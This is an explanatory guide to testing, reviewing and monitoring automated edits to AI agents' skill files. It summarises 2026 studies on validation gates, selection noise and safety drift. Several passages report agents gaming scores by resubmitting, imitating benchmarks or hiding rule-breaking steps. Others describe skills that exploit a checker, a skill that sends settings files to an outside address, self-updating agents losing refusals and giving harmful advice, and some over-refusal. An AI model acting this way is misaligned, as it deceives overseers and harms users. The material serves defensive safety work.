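The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, has a *Skill Improvement Mandate* for agents that work on one of its websites. It tells them to record workarounds, requirements that aren't obvious, conventions that the code doesn't reveal, discoveries from trial and error, and corrections to facts about the project. They should leave out one-off notes, things any developer would know, and temporary conditions, such as a delay in today's queue. If a discovery contradicts an existing skill, the agent should correct that skill instead of adding a conflicting document.

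CNCF reports no measurements, but research on real revisions supports its preference for specific, non-obvious information. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, took rules that developers had added to their skills and wrote requests to which each rule applied. Across 16 models, adding the rule raised the share of answers that followed it by an average of 41 percentage points. Most of the gain came from rules that named a command or path missing from the old skill. For example, the new version of one note-organising skill told the agent to read a particular index file. None of 80 answers mentioned the file with the old skill, but 43 did with the new one.

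These figures apply only when a rule is needed, which may be rare. In more realistic conditions, where agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill, they kept about half of the improvement in taking the required action.

A team can use the idea behind SkillDiff to screen a new rule by asking the model to write a skill on the topic ten times without the file. If all ten drafts contain the proposed rule, adding it will probably make little difference. But rules about safety and permission may need to stay in the file even if the model would usually suggest them.

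CNCF's mandate requires every session to produce a lesson for future agents. That requirement would be a poor fit for a scheduled job, which should be free to finish without an edit.

### Changing one rule or all forty

The export skill's update run now has a checked replacement for the endpoint in rule 17. The table compares a one-rule edit with what a full rewrite might produce.

| Rule | Current text | One-rule edit | Full rewrite |
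|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Send no more than 500 records per batch. | Unchanged | Use moderate batch sizes to avoid timeouts. |
| 17 | Send uploads to *upload-v2*. | Send uploads to *upload-v3*. | Send uploads to *upload-v3*. |
| 38 | Ask before sending data to a new address. | Unchanged | Check new addresses carefully before sending data. |

Both versions correct the endpoint, and the rewrite reads well, but it omits the batch limit and may let the agent decide for itself whether a new address is safe. The earlier trial upload wouldn't reveal either problem, because the script always sends 500 records to an address the team has chosen.

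Suppose that 20 of the 40 rules are ones the model would not come up with by default. If the average SkillsBench loss rates applied, one full rewrite would remove or weaken about ten of those rules and five of the other 20. After thirty rewrites, the totals would be about 16 of the first group and eight of the second.

For the one-rule edit, the model returns the rule's number, old text and new text, along with a link to the provenance entry. A program checks that the old text matches, replaces it and confirms that the other 39 rules are unchanged. The same method works if the team has moved the address to a separate endpoint file.

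The provenance entry also lists an example request in the upload script, which the update job isn't allowed to edit. An engineer should change that example in the same commit, so the agent doesn't find *upload-v3* in the instructions and *upload-v2* in the code.

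## Testing an edit before it is adopted

The one-rule edit to the export skill changes the right line and leaves the other 39 unchanged. But so far only a fixed script has called the new endpoint, so the agent itself should run some exports with the new file before the edit goes live.

### How a validation gate works

A gate needs a set of tasks that a program can score, for example with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It works in five steps:

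1. Run the agent with the current file on the validation tasks and record the average score.
2. Have a model propose an edit, using evidence from other tasks.
3. Apply the edit to a copy of the file.
4. Run the agent with the copy on the same validation tasks, with the same model, tools and settings.
5. If the copy meets the condition, make it the current file. Otherwise discard it.

If *S*(*F*) is the average score with file *F*, the strictest common condition is

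adopt the candidate if *S*(candidate) > *S*(current)

The > comparison rejects ties, so an edit that makes no measurable difference is not adopted. Replacing > with ≥ accepts ties, which lets a search explore more versions of the file, but the file can then change many times without improving.

Developers have to split the tasks into three groups: training tasks to supply evidence for edits, validation tasks to choose which edits to keep, and test tasks to measure the final result. They often call the validation tasks "held-out" because the model that writes the edits never sees them, but only the test tasks are truly held out, since the validation results are used to choose the edits.

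### SkillOpt

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, describe a system built around a strict gate. They work at Microsoft and three universities in Shanghai, and they treat a skill file much as engineers treat a model's weights during training. One model does the tasks. A second, the optimizer model, edits the skill. By default the system goes through the training tasks four times, and each pass is called an epoch. Each epoch repeats these steps:

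1. The agent attempts 40 training tasks with the current skill.
2. The optimizer model reads the results in groups of eight, with failures and successes in separate groups, and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. Reading several results together helps it tell a recurring mistake from a one-off.
3. It merges and ranks the proposals and keeps at most four. This limit falls to two later in the run.
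4. The agent tries the edited skill on the validation tasks, and the gate adopts it only if the score rises.
5. If the score doesn't rise, SkillOpt stores the rejected edits with the drop they caused. The optimizer model sees this list for the rest of the epoch, so that it can avoid proposing the same thing again.

From the second epoch on, each epoch ends with a "slow update". The agent runs the same 20 training tasks with the previous epoch's skill and with the current one. The optimizer model reviews which tasks improved, got worse or still fail, then writes general guidance into a block of the skill that the ordinary steps can't edit. This guidance has to pass the gate too. The optimizer model also keeps notes on which kinds of edit have worked, but these notes never become part of the skill.

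Yang and colleagues tested 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness, and SkillOpt came first or tied for first in all of them. With GPT-5.5 in plain chat, the average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3% with SkillOpt. Picking the best rival method separately for each benchmark would have given 76.9%. The finished GPT-5.5 skills were short, between 379 and 1,995 tokens, and each came from one to four accepted updates.

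On OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury bulletins, the gain over having no skill was 39.0 points after a single accepted update. That figure includes whatever the 145-token starting file contributed. A human-written skill gained 33.8 points on the same questions. Training also used many tokens, between 21 million and 214 million per benchmark.

Yang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. SearchQA has questions to be answered briefly from web snippets, SpreadsheetBench has spreadsheet-editing tasks, and LiveMath has multiple-choice questions about recent mathematics papers.

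| Version | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.1% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| No limit on edits | 84.6% | 75.7% | 57.3% |
| No store of rejected edits | 85.5% | 72.9% | 58.9% |
| No slow update or private notes | 86.3% | 55.0% | 59.7% |

The large drop on SpreadsheetBench is good evidence for the slow update, because removing only the private notes lowered the score there by just 1.8 points. The other differences are less certain. In another of the paper's comparisons, apparently the same default set-up scored 56.5% on LiveMath, which is lower than the score of the version with no limit on edits. Every version keeps the gate, so the experiment doesn't show how much the gate contributes.

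### The nightly mode

The project's code repository, Microsoft's *SkillOpt*, saves a snapshot of the skill at every step, with the proposed changes and their scores. A team can therefore see which step introduced a rule and the evidence for it.

Microsoft's *SkillOpt-Sleep* describes a mode the project has since added for everyday use. The mode reviews a user's past Claude Code sessions, on request or every night, reruns recurring tasks, and proposes changes to CLAUDE.md and to skills. By default, a gate keeps only changes that raise the score on set-aside tasks. The live files don't change until the user adopts the proposals, unless the user has asked for automatic adoption.

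The default run is a mock replay that makes no paid model calls, according to *Skillopt Sleep*, Claude Marketplaces' directory entry for the tool. The replay shows how the process works, but users have to connect a real model to get evidence that an edit helps.

The nightly mode learns only from past sessions, but the same kind of gate can test an edit from a web page, as long as some of the tasks depend on the edited rule.

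*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) used the released nightly code in a safety experiment, with blocks of three tasks and up to four edits per block. On the harmful tasks, the judge counted reaching the harmful goal as a success, so the strict gate could adopt an edit because it made the agent better at causing harm. A gate protects only the behavior its score measures, so one that scored only completed uploads could also adopt an edit that deleted rule 38, the rule about asking before using a new address.

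### What ten rounds of editing produce

SkillOpt's headline scores are from the end of each run. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) tracked the edits round by round, using three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and five benchmarks. DeepSeek couldn't read the page images in one benchmark, which left 14 model-benchmark pairs.

For each pair, they ran the process three times from the same starting skill. The optimizer saw both successful and failed attempts in one run, only failures in another, and only successes in the third. That made 42 runs of up to ten rounds each. In each round, the agent usually attempted 40 training tasks, the optimizer proposed up to four edits, and the agent then attempted all the validation tasks with the edited skill. A candidate that tied with the current skill became the starting point for the next round,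 but only a higher score counted as a new best.

The 42 runs produced 388 candidates, and 55 of them set a new best in validation. Most of those came early.

| Rounds | Candidates | New bests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 167 | 38 | 23% |
| 5–10 | 221 | 17 | 8% |

Liu and colleagues then chose one skill for each pair by its validation score. They kept the starting skill in three pairs and chose an edited skill in the other 11. Nine of those 11 edited skills also did better than the starting skill on the test tasks.

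Six of the 11 winners first appeared in rounds 6 to 9, so stopping after round 4 would have avoided testing more than half of the candidates but missed most of the winners. With GPT-5.5 on SearchQA, the first round raised the validation score from 80.0% to 81.0%, and the next seven rounds produced nothing better. Round 9 added one clause, telling the agent to give only the value when a question asks for a property such as a colour, and the score reached 82.0%. That last gain is two questions out of 200, so it's unclear whether the long search was worth it.

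### Why failures were more useful than successes

All 11 winning edits came from runs in which the optimizer saw failed attempts. Nine came from runs in which it also saw successful attempts, and two from runs in which it saw only failures. If all three conditions had been equally likely to produce a winning edit, there would have been about a 1% chance that all 11 came from runs with failures.

The records of failed attempts contained more information than those of successful ones. They often included the checking program's message, which showed the expected answer next to the agent's, so the optimizer could see what to correct. A successful attempt shows that a sequence of actions worked, but not which actions mattered.

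In one DeepSeek run on LiveMath, the optimizer inferred from eight successful attempts that the agent should look for the "strongest" statement. It also told the agent to answer with the full text of an option instead of its letter. The validation score fell from 40.0% to 11.4%, and the gate rejected the edit.

Successful answers alone can be enough when they share a simple pattern. In a wider comparison of eight models on SearchQA, the success-only run did best for Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5-Plus, raising test scores by 3.8 and 2.9 points respectively. In both cases, the successful answers shared a short, conventional form that the optimizer could turn into a rule.

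Including successes along with failures helps the optimizer identify what to preserve. For a scheduled job, it is also useful to keep detailed logs of failures, including the error message and the result the user expected.

### A gain of two tasks

With GPT-5.5 on LiveMath, the winning skill gained 5.7 points in validation but lost 6.6 points on the test. The study's appendix gives the number of correct answers.

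| LiveMath, GPT-5.5 | Starting skill | Chosen skill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 18 of 35 | 20 of 35 | +2 tasks |
| Test | 52 of 106 | 45 of 106 | −7 tasks |

The validation gain was two questions. The standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* near 50% and *n* = 35, the standard error is about 8.5 points for each skill and 12 points for the difference between them. The observed gain was less than half the standard error of the difference. Testing both skills on the same questions usually makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this formula implies, but a gain of two questions is still very weak evidence. Even if only two answers had changed and both had improved, an edit with no real effect would do equally well one time in four.

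The fall on the test isn't solid evidence either. Its standard error is about seven points, roughly the size of the fall itself. The other two GPT-5.5 runs on LiveMath never beat the starting skill, so Liu and colleagues tested the unchanged file two more times. It got 43 and 46 questions right, compared with 52 the first time. That makes its average 47, only two more than the edited skill's 45.

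In a further check that ran each skill three times on a fixed panel of 100 questions, the edited skill scored an average of six points higher. Liu and colleagues present this as a case where validation and test results conflict. The repeated runs suggest that the edit had little effect in either direction, and that 35 tasks were too few to measure its effect.

A rough formula gives the number of tasks needed with each file to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level:

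*n* ≈ 16 *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

*n* is about 1,200 for a gain of 5.7 points from a pass rate near 50%, and about 30 for a gain of 35 points.

### A gain of 100 tasks

SpreadsheetBench is at the other extreme. GPT-5.5 passed 16 of 39 validation tasks with the starting skill and 32 with the winning skill. On the test set, the number of tasks passed rose from 141 to 241 of 281, a gain of 35.6 percentage points, or about ten standard errors.

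The agent had been writing formulas that nothing calculated before the checking program read the file, so the program read those cells as empty. The winning skill included instructions for the agent to calculate each value itself, save the workbook, reopen it and confirm that the required cells were full. Yang and colleagues' SpreadsheetBench skill contains much the same rule, which probably explains part of its 38.9-point gain.

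The gain in test scores doesn't show how much the rule would help an ordinary user. Someone who opens the workbook in Excel would see the formula's result, and someone who asks for a formula probably wants one. Through the edit, the agent learned about the checking program as well as about spreadsheets. New test tasks can't reveal this if the same program marks them. Liu and colleagues used a second program to rescore 100 outputs from a closely related skill and found the same gain, but that program also reads stored values.

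The gain was also concentrated in one type of task. On new workbooks, the winning skill added 53.3 points on tasks that change particular cells but only 2.9 on tasks that change whole sheets.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Every score is partly luck, so picking the file with the highest score partly selects for luck. In one run in Liu and colleagues' study, Gemini produced no changes to its OfficeQA skill, so the agent went through the 49 validation tasks eight times with an identical file. It passed between 35 and 41 of them each time. The recorded score for the starting file was 38, so a gate that compared only scores would have adopted the same file as an improvement of three tasks, or about six percentage points. The study's gate avoided this by checking that the files were different.

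For *k* equally good candidates whose scores vary from run to run with standard deviation σ, the best score will on average exceed the true one by

*c*ₖ σ, where *c*₂ ≈ 0.56, *c*₅ ≈ 1.16 and *c*₁₀ ≈ 1.54

The eight Gemini runs had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. With that much noise, the best of ten edits that had no effect would appear to gain about six points.

In the main results, the 11 winning skills gained an average of 17.6 points in validation but 12.6 on the test, and ten of the 11 gained less on the test. Differences between the two sets of tasks may explain some of the gap, but selection must account for part of it.

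Choosing settings by their test scores can inflate results, just as choosing edits that way can. SkillOpt reports headline GPT-5.5 scores of 87.3% on SearchQA, 80.7% on SpreadsheetBench and 66.9% on LiveMath. These match the scores of the best settings in the paper's comparisons on the same data split. The default settings scored 87.1%, 77.5% and 61.3%. If Yang and colleagues picked the settings by their test scores, the headline figures are a little too high, though the gains over using no skill remain large.

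*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) recommends keeping the current file unless a candidate improves on it by more than selecting the highest score would produce by chance. A team can estimate that threshold by running several identical copies of the current file and measuring how far the best score exceeds the average. Rerunning the current file alongside each finalist also helps. SkillOpt instead reuses the file's stored score, so a lucky score makes the file too hard for every later candidate to replace, and an unlucky one makes it too easy.

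The same paper suggests using token counts to break a tie, but only when the difference is bigger than the difference between two runs of the same file. Of 59 edits made with DeepSeek models, only five kept the success rate and added no tokens. The number of extra steps the agent took explained 93% of the variation in added tokens, while the change in the skill's length explained 10%. A short rule can therefore add many tokens if it makes the agent do more work, and the only reliable way to find out is to run it.

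### When an agent games the test

An agent that can see its own score may try to raise it without improving the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, monitored this in a project at Anthropic. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train faults such as deception out of small models. They changed the models' weights instead of an instruction file, but followed a similar loop of proposing a method, getting a score and trying again.

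Of 1,601 monitored runs, Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4%, just under 40, for cheating. Most of the cheating took one of three forms:

- submitting an unchanged method again in the hope of a luckier score
- building training data that imitated the benchmark
- hiding a step that broke the rules, such as secretly using benchmark data.

The true rate could be higher, since the 2.4% includes only what the monitoring caught. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by the research group Arcadia Impact, describes a run in which one agent spent some of its time gaming the metric. A researcher who knew the task well missed it, and the group noticed only when it analysed the logs.

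All three forms have equivalents in an update run. The updating agent could submit the same edit every night until it passed, write a rule that worked only for the test account, or copy an expected answer into the skill. Chen and colleagues' safeguards carry over fairly well. The operating system kept the agents from reading the held-out data, even if they disobeyed instructions. A monitor had to approve each method's code before a separate evaluator would score it, and any later change to the code cancelled the approval. For a skill, a program can compare the tested file with the file about to go live and stop the update if they differ.

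Even with these safeguards, repeated attempts can still produce a high score by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best result, chosen from about 150 scored methods, is "biased upwards". They therefore also tested the chosen methods with an open-ended audit that they had not used to choose them.

### A test plan for the export skill

A strict gate would reject the correct edit to rule 17. The old endpoint, *upload-v2*, works until 30 December, so the agent should complete every ordinary export with either the old or the edited instruction file. The scores would tie, so the gate would keep the old address until exports began to fail.

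The solution is to add tasks that reproduce the future change. In the test environment, a program can block *upload-v2* and leave *upload-v3* open. The current file should then fail and the edited one should succeed. On ordinary exports, the edited file only needs to do as well as the current one. A minimum plan has four checks:

| Check | Runs with current file | Runs with edited file | Condition |
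|---|---|---|---|
| Five exports with *upload-v2* blocked | 5 | 5 | The current file fails and the edited file completes all five |
| Twenty ordinary exports with both endpoints open | 20 | 20 | The edited file completes every export that the current file completes |
| Two tasks for rules 12 and 38, three times each | 0 | 6 | No batch exceeds 500 records, and the agent asks before using a new address |
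| Ten held-out exports, run once at the end | 0 | 10 | The edited file completes all ten |

That comes to 66 agent runs, all of which use made-up records and include the earlier check on outgoing requests. The agent should load the skill as it does in normal work, so that the runs also test whether it opens the file.

If the two files give different results on an ordinary export, the team should repeat that export three times with each file. Repeating only the failed run until it passes would bring back the selection problem.

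The team should write the tasks and conditions before it sees the edit, and the updating agent shouldn't be able to read or change them. Two or three attempts per fact are enough, and a program should reject any file identical to one it has already tested. If the edit fails on the ten held-out exports and someone uses that result to revise it, those exports become validation tasks, and the next version needs new held-out exports.

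The plan can be this short because a program has already confirmed that the other 39 rules are unchanged. A full rewrite would need tests for all 40. Even so, 35 exports without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, which would be one or two failures a day at 20 exports a day. Until 30 December, the old endpoint still works, so the company can restore the old rule and repeat a failed export.

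An edit meant to improve performance is much harder to test. Suppose the agent reads on a web page that batches of 1,000 records would cut the failure rate from 4% to 2%. By the formula above, checking that claim would take about 1,200 exports with each file, or roughly two months of the company's normal work per file.

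## Approving edits and watching for drift

Even if the edited export skill passes every test, someone still has to decide whether it goes live. After many approved edits, the team also needs to check that the agent hasn't changed in a way nobody intended.

### How Warp reviews edits

Engineers at Warp complained that the company's code review agent made unhelpful comments. Rewriting its prompt by hand helped, but the team couldn't keep doing that as use grew. According to Anthropic's August 2026 account, the underlying problem was that the engineers' feedback disappeared when each session ended.

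Warp's solution uses two skills. A working skill contains an agent's instructions for its job, such as reviewing code. An improver skill contains instructions for a separate agent, which runs on a schedule, compares the working agent's suggestions with people's responses, and proposes a small edit to the working skill.

One of Warp's agents labels new issues (bug reports and requests) on GitHub. On a sample issue, it left out the label "ready to spec", which tells contributors that they can start writing a specification. The correction took five steps:

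1. A maintainer commented on the issue, explaining which label was missing and why it applied.
2. On its next scheduled run, the improver used a script bundled with its skill to collect recent issues that had feedback.
3. It drafted the smallest edit that covered the comment. The new rule applies the label when an issue describes a real problem, even if nobody has decided what the interface should look like.
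4. It opened a pull request, which is a proposed change that people can review before merging it into the main version. The description explained which feedback had prompted the edit.
5. A person reviewed and merged the edit, and the labelling agent followed the new rule from its next run.

Hundreds of people contribute to Warp's open-source repository, so some of the feedback will be wrong. Warp recommends limiting whose feedback counts, giving the improver enough context to check it, and having a person either filter the feedback or review the final edit. If the improver also reads the web, reviewing the final edit is safer, because a person who only filters feedback won't see what the improver took from web pages.

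The account includes no measured gain, so it is evidence that the arrangement is practical but not that it makes agents better. Warp also suggests giving the improver overall figures, such as cost and the time to merge a change. People should watch these figures, but they make poor targets because a review agent could shorten the time to merge by no longer raising objections.

### Which edits need a person

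Warp has a person approve every edit. The alternatives are to ask only about risky edits or to adopt everything that passes the tests.

| Arrangement | Edits that wait for a person | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | All | A person can stop any change | Edits pile up, and people may approve them without reading |
| Review by risk | Those marked as risky | People spend their time on the edits that matter most | A wrong risk label lets a harmful edit through |
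| Automatic adoption | None | Corrections take effect at once | The automatic checks are the only protection |

Dreaming leaves this choice to the team, while Hermes's background review adopts its edits automatically by default.

Reviewing edits according to their risk is a good compromise if the risk label is reliable. A model's score isn't enough, because PalmDr's system automatically adopted a rule that one model had rated 9 for risk. The earlier list of permitted changes is a better guide. Edits on the list can go live after their tests, and all others wait for a person's approval.

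*Practice Makes Unsafe* measured how well automatic checks work without a person. Agents alternated between malicious tasks and related harmless ones, saving skills as they went, and then did three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and update method saved unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the harm carried over into the new session.

The study's safeguard, SafeEvolve, has a model check each skill when the agent writes it, then tracks the results when the agent reuses it. It can delete or narrow risky text but can't add any. On OpenClaw, it reduced the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, though some harmful skills still got past the checks. Half of the learning tasks were malicious, so neither figure predicts how often an ordinary team would have trouble.

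### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer needs four things: the exact difference, the source, the test results and the permissions affected. For rule 17, the pull request could show them like this:

| Item | What the reviewer sees for rule 17 |
|---|---|
| Difference | *upload-v2* becomes *upload-v3*; the other 39 rules are identical; the example in the upload script needs the same change |
| Source | Provider's release note of 1 October, with the exact passage; a blog post disagrees because its author used a preview |
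| Test results | All four checks passed in 66 runs; this was the first version tested; nobody tested larger batches or other types of account |
| Permissions affected | Data goes to a new endpoint on the same provider's domain; no new tools, commands or recipients |

The test results should include the number of earlier versions that failed, because the best of ten attempts is more likely to have passed by luck than a single attempt.

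A program should fill in the permissions line, since the updating agent's own description can make a dangerous edit sound routine. In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe*, a user asks Claude Code to add a Git hook (a command that Git runs automatically) and save it as the team's standard. The hook sends local settings files to an outside address, but the agent saves the procedure as a skill for syncing configuration. Much later, someone asks only for the standard hooks, and the agent installs one that sends the files out. A reviewer could easily miss the danger in a summary, but not in a permissions line that said "sends local settings files to an outside address".

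### Learning from corrections during a task

Warp's improver learns from comments on finished work. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces VibeTrace, a system built on OpenCode that also collects corrections while the agent is working. VibeTrace displays each run as a graph of actions. A user can comment on a step, go back to an earlier step and redirect the agent, or correct the final result.

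A model then turns the correction into a change that creates, revises, merges or removes a skill. The change comes with a record of the run and feedback that led to it. For instance, if a user makes the agent inspect existing code before editing a file, the skill records the general habit of inspecting first.

Yan, Lei and colleagues had an agent learn from 30 software tasks, then tested its skills on 20 held-out tasks, five times each. The pass rate was 65.0% without skills and 68.0% with skills learned using feedback, and cost fell by 15.5%. Skills learned from the runs without feedback left the pass rate at 65.0%. The gain from feedback therefore averages 0.6 tasks out of 20, which is too small to be convincing.

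The experiment also used fixed sentences as feedback instead of comments from people. One, for example, told the agent to find the root cause more carefully. Which sentence the agent received depended on whether the benchmark's tests had passed. A real user's correction might contain much more useful information, or might be wrong.

VibeTrace also lets a model decide which changes to adopt. A change qualifies only if the model expects it to save tokens, time and tool calls. A correction that taught the agent to ask before sending data to a new address would usually add a step, so the system would probably reject it. A person should decide whether to adopt safety corrections instead.

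The graph may be the more useful part for reviewers. In a study with 20 people, those using VibeTrace answered 95% of questions about an agent's run correctly, taking 44 seconds per question on average. With ordinary logs, people answered 76% correctly and took about 100 seconds.

### Safety can weaken without an obviously bad edit

A reviewer can approve a series of harmless-looking edits and still end up with a less careful agent. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this "misevolution". In their main experiment on memory, a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software tasks for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with those strategies in its context and the model's weights unchanged.

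| Response to harmful requests | Before | After three rounds | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

Warning the agent to use its memories only for reference and make its own decision restored some of its lost caution, but not most of it.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues tested whether agents would copy a shortcut that had worked before. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback. In one, a medical agent that had earned good feedback for reassuring people told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. Seven leading models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average when given these histories, and in none without them. The researchers wrote the histories to encourage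 shortcuts, so the rate measures how susceptible the models were, not how often such histories arise.

The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, Shao and colleagues tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then learned to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This was one simulation with one model, but it is a reason to run safety tests after every adopted edit, not just quarterly.

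A harmful edit sometimes contains no suspicious sentence for a reviewer to find. Shao and colleagues used a program to improve a coding agent's workflow, and the resulting workflow made three attempts and chose the best. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step favored more detailed answers, which were sometimes more harmful.

### Evidence from 2026

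Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same kind of decline with different agents and tests. They let seven models collect experience only from harmless tasks, then used three benchmarks to measure how often each carried out harmful requests. All seven became less safe on every benchmark.

They also checked whether a longer prompt alone could explain the result. The control replaced the experience with extra system instructions of the same length. These are the results for three of the models on BrowserART, a test of harmful requests to web agents:

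| Model | Unsafe before | Unsafe with experience | Unsafe with extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The drop in safety therefore came from the content of the experience. Zhao and colleagues argue that an agent learns from successful tasks how to finish a job, but rarely when to stop. Giving GPT-4o more pieces of experience at once made it even less safe. Adding examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some harmless requests too.

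*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, and paired each self-updating agent with an otherwise identical one that couldn't update. The agents worked as personal assistants, and no user asked them to do anything unsafe during the learning tasks. In nearly every comparison, the self-updating agent completed more of the later tasks but also caused safety failures that the other agent avoided. Das and colleagues searched for tasks that would produce this pattern, so the study shows that it can happen but not how often.

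These experiments mostly stored experience as memories or strategies, but a rule in SKILL.md also reaches the model as text in its context. It is unknown whether facts from the web have the same effect. The agent has no reason to become less careful after adding a new endpoint name, but it might after adding ten tips for finishing exports without interruptions.

### When the library keeps growing

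Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, studied what happens across a whole collection of skills. They use "library drift" to mean that the accumulated skills make an agent perform worse than it would with none. They describe three stages:

1. The agent saves skills without checking whether they help.
2. As duplicates and outdated skills accumulate, the search for a relevant skill returns more of the wrong ones.
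3. A wrong skill misleads the agent without causing an error message, so the failure looks like an ordinary hard task.

They tested a system meant to prevent this, using Opus 4.7 on 100 difficult Python problems. The agent learned from 60 problems over 100 rounds and was tested on the other 40 to measure its progress. The full system kept at most 50 active skills, retired those with a poor record and gave the model a guide to writing new ones. The table compares the last ten rounds with the first ten, averaged over three runs.

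| Version | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|
| Full system, limit of 50 skills | +32.8 points |
| Limit of 100 skills | +31.7 points |
| No writing guide | +18.7 points |
| Agent always uses the closest match | +7.7 points |
| Agent writes skills but never uses them | +0.2 points |
| Stricter retirement, after 20 uses instead of 100 | −1.9 points |

Despite the paper's title, this experiment doesn't show that unchecked growth makes agents worse. No version had an unlimited skill library, and doubling the limit barely changed the average, although results varied more from run to run. The only decline, less than one problem out of 40, came from retiring skills too soon, which left only two active. The best evidence about retrieval is that most of the gain disappeared when the agent had to use the closest matching skill and couldn't choose to use none.

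The retirement rule also has a flaw. It gives each skill a score of

(successes − failures) / uses

and retires the skill if the score is −0.10 or lower after 100 uses. A skill that raised the pass rate on very hard tasks from 10% to 40% would score −0.20, so the system would retire it. A fairer rule would compare runs with and without the skill.

Two other studies indirectly support the idea that more skills aren't necessarily better. In *Selm* (2026), adding five skills to a library of five left accuracy on spreadsheet tasks at 17.5%. In the next round, the system added two skills and voted down four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%, but it's unclear which change helped. *SkillFlow* (2026) found that weaker configurations often accumulated more skills without comparable gains, though this may also be because weaker models write worse skills. It also found that errors in a skill tended to carry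 over to later tasks.

A team therefore has good reason to merge duplicate skills and check that its agent opens the right one, but there is no known number of skills at which a library becomes too big. *SkillOps* (2026) suggests a more useful health check of how often the agent uses each skill, how many near-copies exist, whether skills still fit together, how often they fail and whether they have tests.

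### Four kinds of drift

Drift in an instruction file can take several forms, and each needs a different check.

| Kind | Example in the export skill | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost safety rule | "Ask before sending data to a new address" becomes "check new addresses carefully" | Compare protected rules word for word |
| Widened scope | Permission to skip a check for test accounts spreads to real customers | Test cases just outside the intended scope |
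| Conflicting rules | One rule says to stop after a failed upload, while another says to keep trying | Read the whole file and test cases where both rules apply |
| Overfitting to recent complaints | After complaints about slow exports, the agent stops checking the stored file | Rerun old tasks unrelated to the complaints |

Comparing the old and new instruction files word for word will show whether a rewrite dropped a safety rule. But an agent can become less careful without losing a rule, as Shao and colleagues found, so the team also has to test its behaviour.

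Scope often widens because a rule that made sense in one place is applied in another. Das and colleagues include cases where an agent carries information or permissions from one part of a user's life into another, such as from a medical appointment to an employer's request. Warp's "ready to spec" edit also widened a rule, but deliberately. One such edit is reasonable, but after several more the label could apply to almost every issue and be of little use to contributors.

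Rules can conflict even if each was right when it was added. *Skill-V* (2026) argues that an agent should keep testing its stored rules against new experience as the library grows, rather than testing only new rules.

*SKILL-KD* (2026) gives an example of overfitting. In a skill for answering questions about documents, one case led the system to add units to the rule for reporting numbers, as in "10 mg". Another led it to drop units already stated in the question, and a later one changed the rule again for currencies. In a different test, a spreadsheet skill grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, with some rules tied to individual cells. Each rule recorded a real failure, but most future spreadsheets won't have the same problem in the same cell.

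*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* uses "drift" to mean that a skill has gone out of date even though its file has not changed, and reports this in 22 of 49 real skills. Its checker, SkillGuard, caught only 12 of the 22. Monitoring therefore has to cover changes in outside services as well as changes to the file.

### A monitoring procedure

Lin and colleagues describe the danger of an update job editing its own safety checks. To prevent this, the team should keep its rules on data recipients, deletion and permission in a separate file that only a person can change. The harness should load this file in every session and enforce the rules with permission settings where it can.

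**The team should keep a fixed set of tests.** It should include ordinary tasks, requests that the agent should refuse or ask about, and similar but harmless requests that it should carry out. The harmless requests help detect the over-refusal that Zhao and colleagues found. The team can add new tests but should leave the old ones unchanged so that it can compare results from different months.

A small set of tests will reveal a collapse but not a slight decline. If an agent's refusal rate fell to 54.4%, as in Shao and colleagues' experiment, it would almost certainly fail at least one of 20 refusal tests. But an agent that failed 5% of the time would have a 36% chance of passing all 20. Detecting a rise in unsafe behaviour from 17% to 23% would take about 700 tests with each file, by the same formula as before. Combining several months of results helps, as long as the file hasn't changed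 much over that time.

**The team should compare each new version of the instruction file with the original as well as with last week's version.** If each weekly edit lowered the success rate by half a percentage point, no weekly comparison would detect it. After 26 weeks the loss would be 13 points, which the team could detect with about 240 runs of each file. Both files should run on the current model, so that a model upgrade doesn't hide the effect of the edits. The team should also correct outdated facts in its copy of the original, such as an old endpoint, or the test will mostly measure the effect of those facts. Once a month, someone should read all the differences from the original.

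**The team should save every version of the instruction file.** Git keeps the text, and the team should store the provenance entry, test results and approver's name with it. The team should also save the agent's memory and scheduled jobs, since the agent may have copied an instruction into them.

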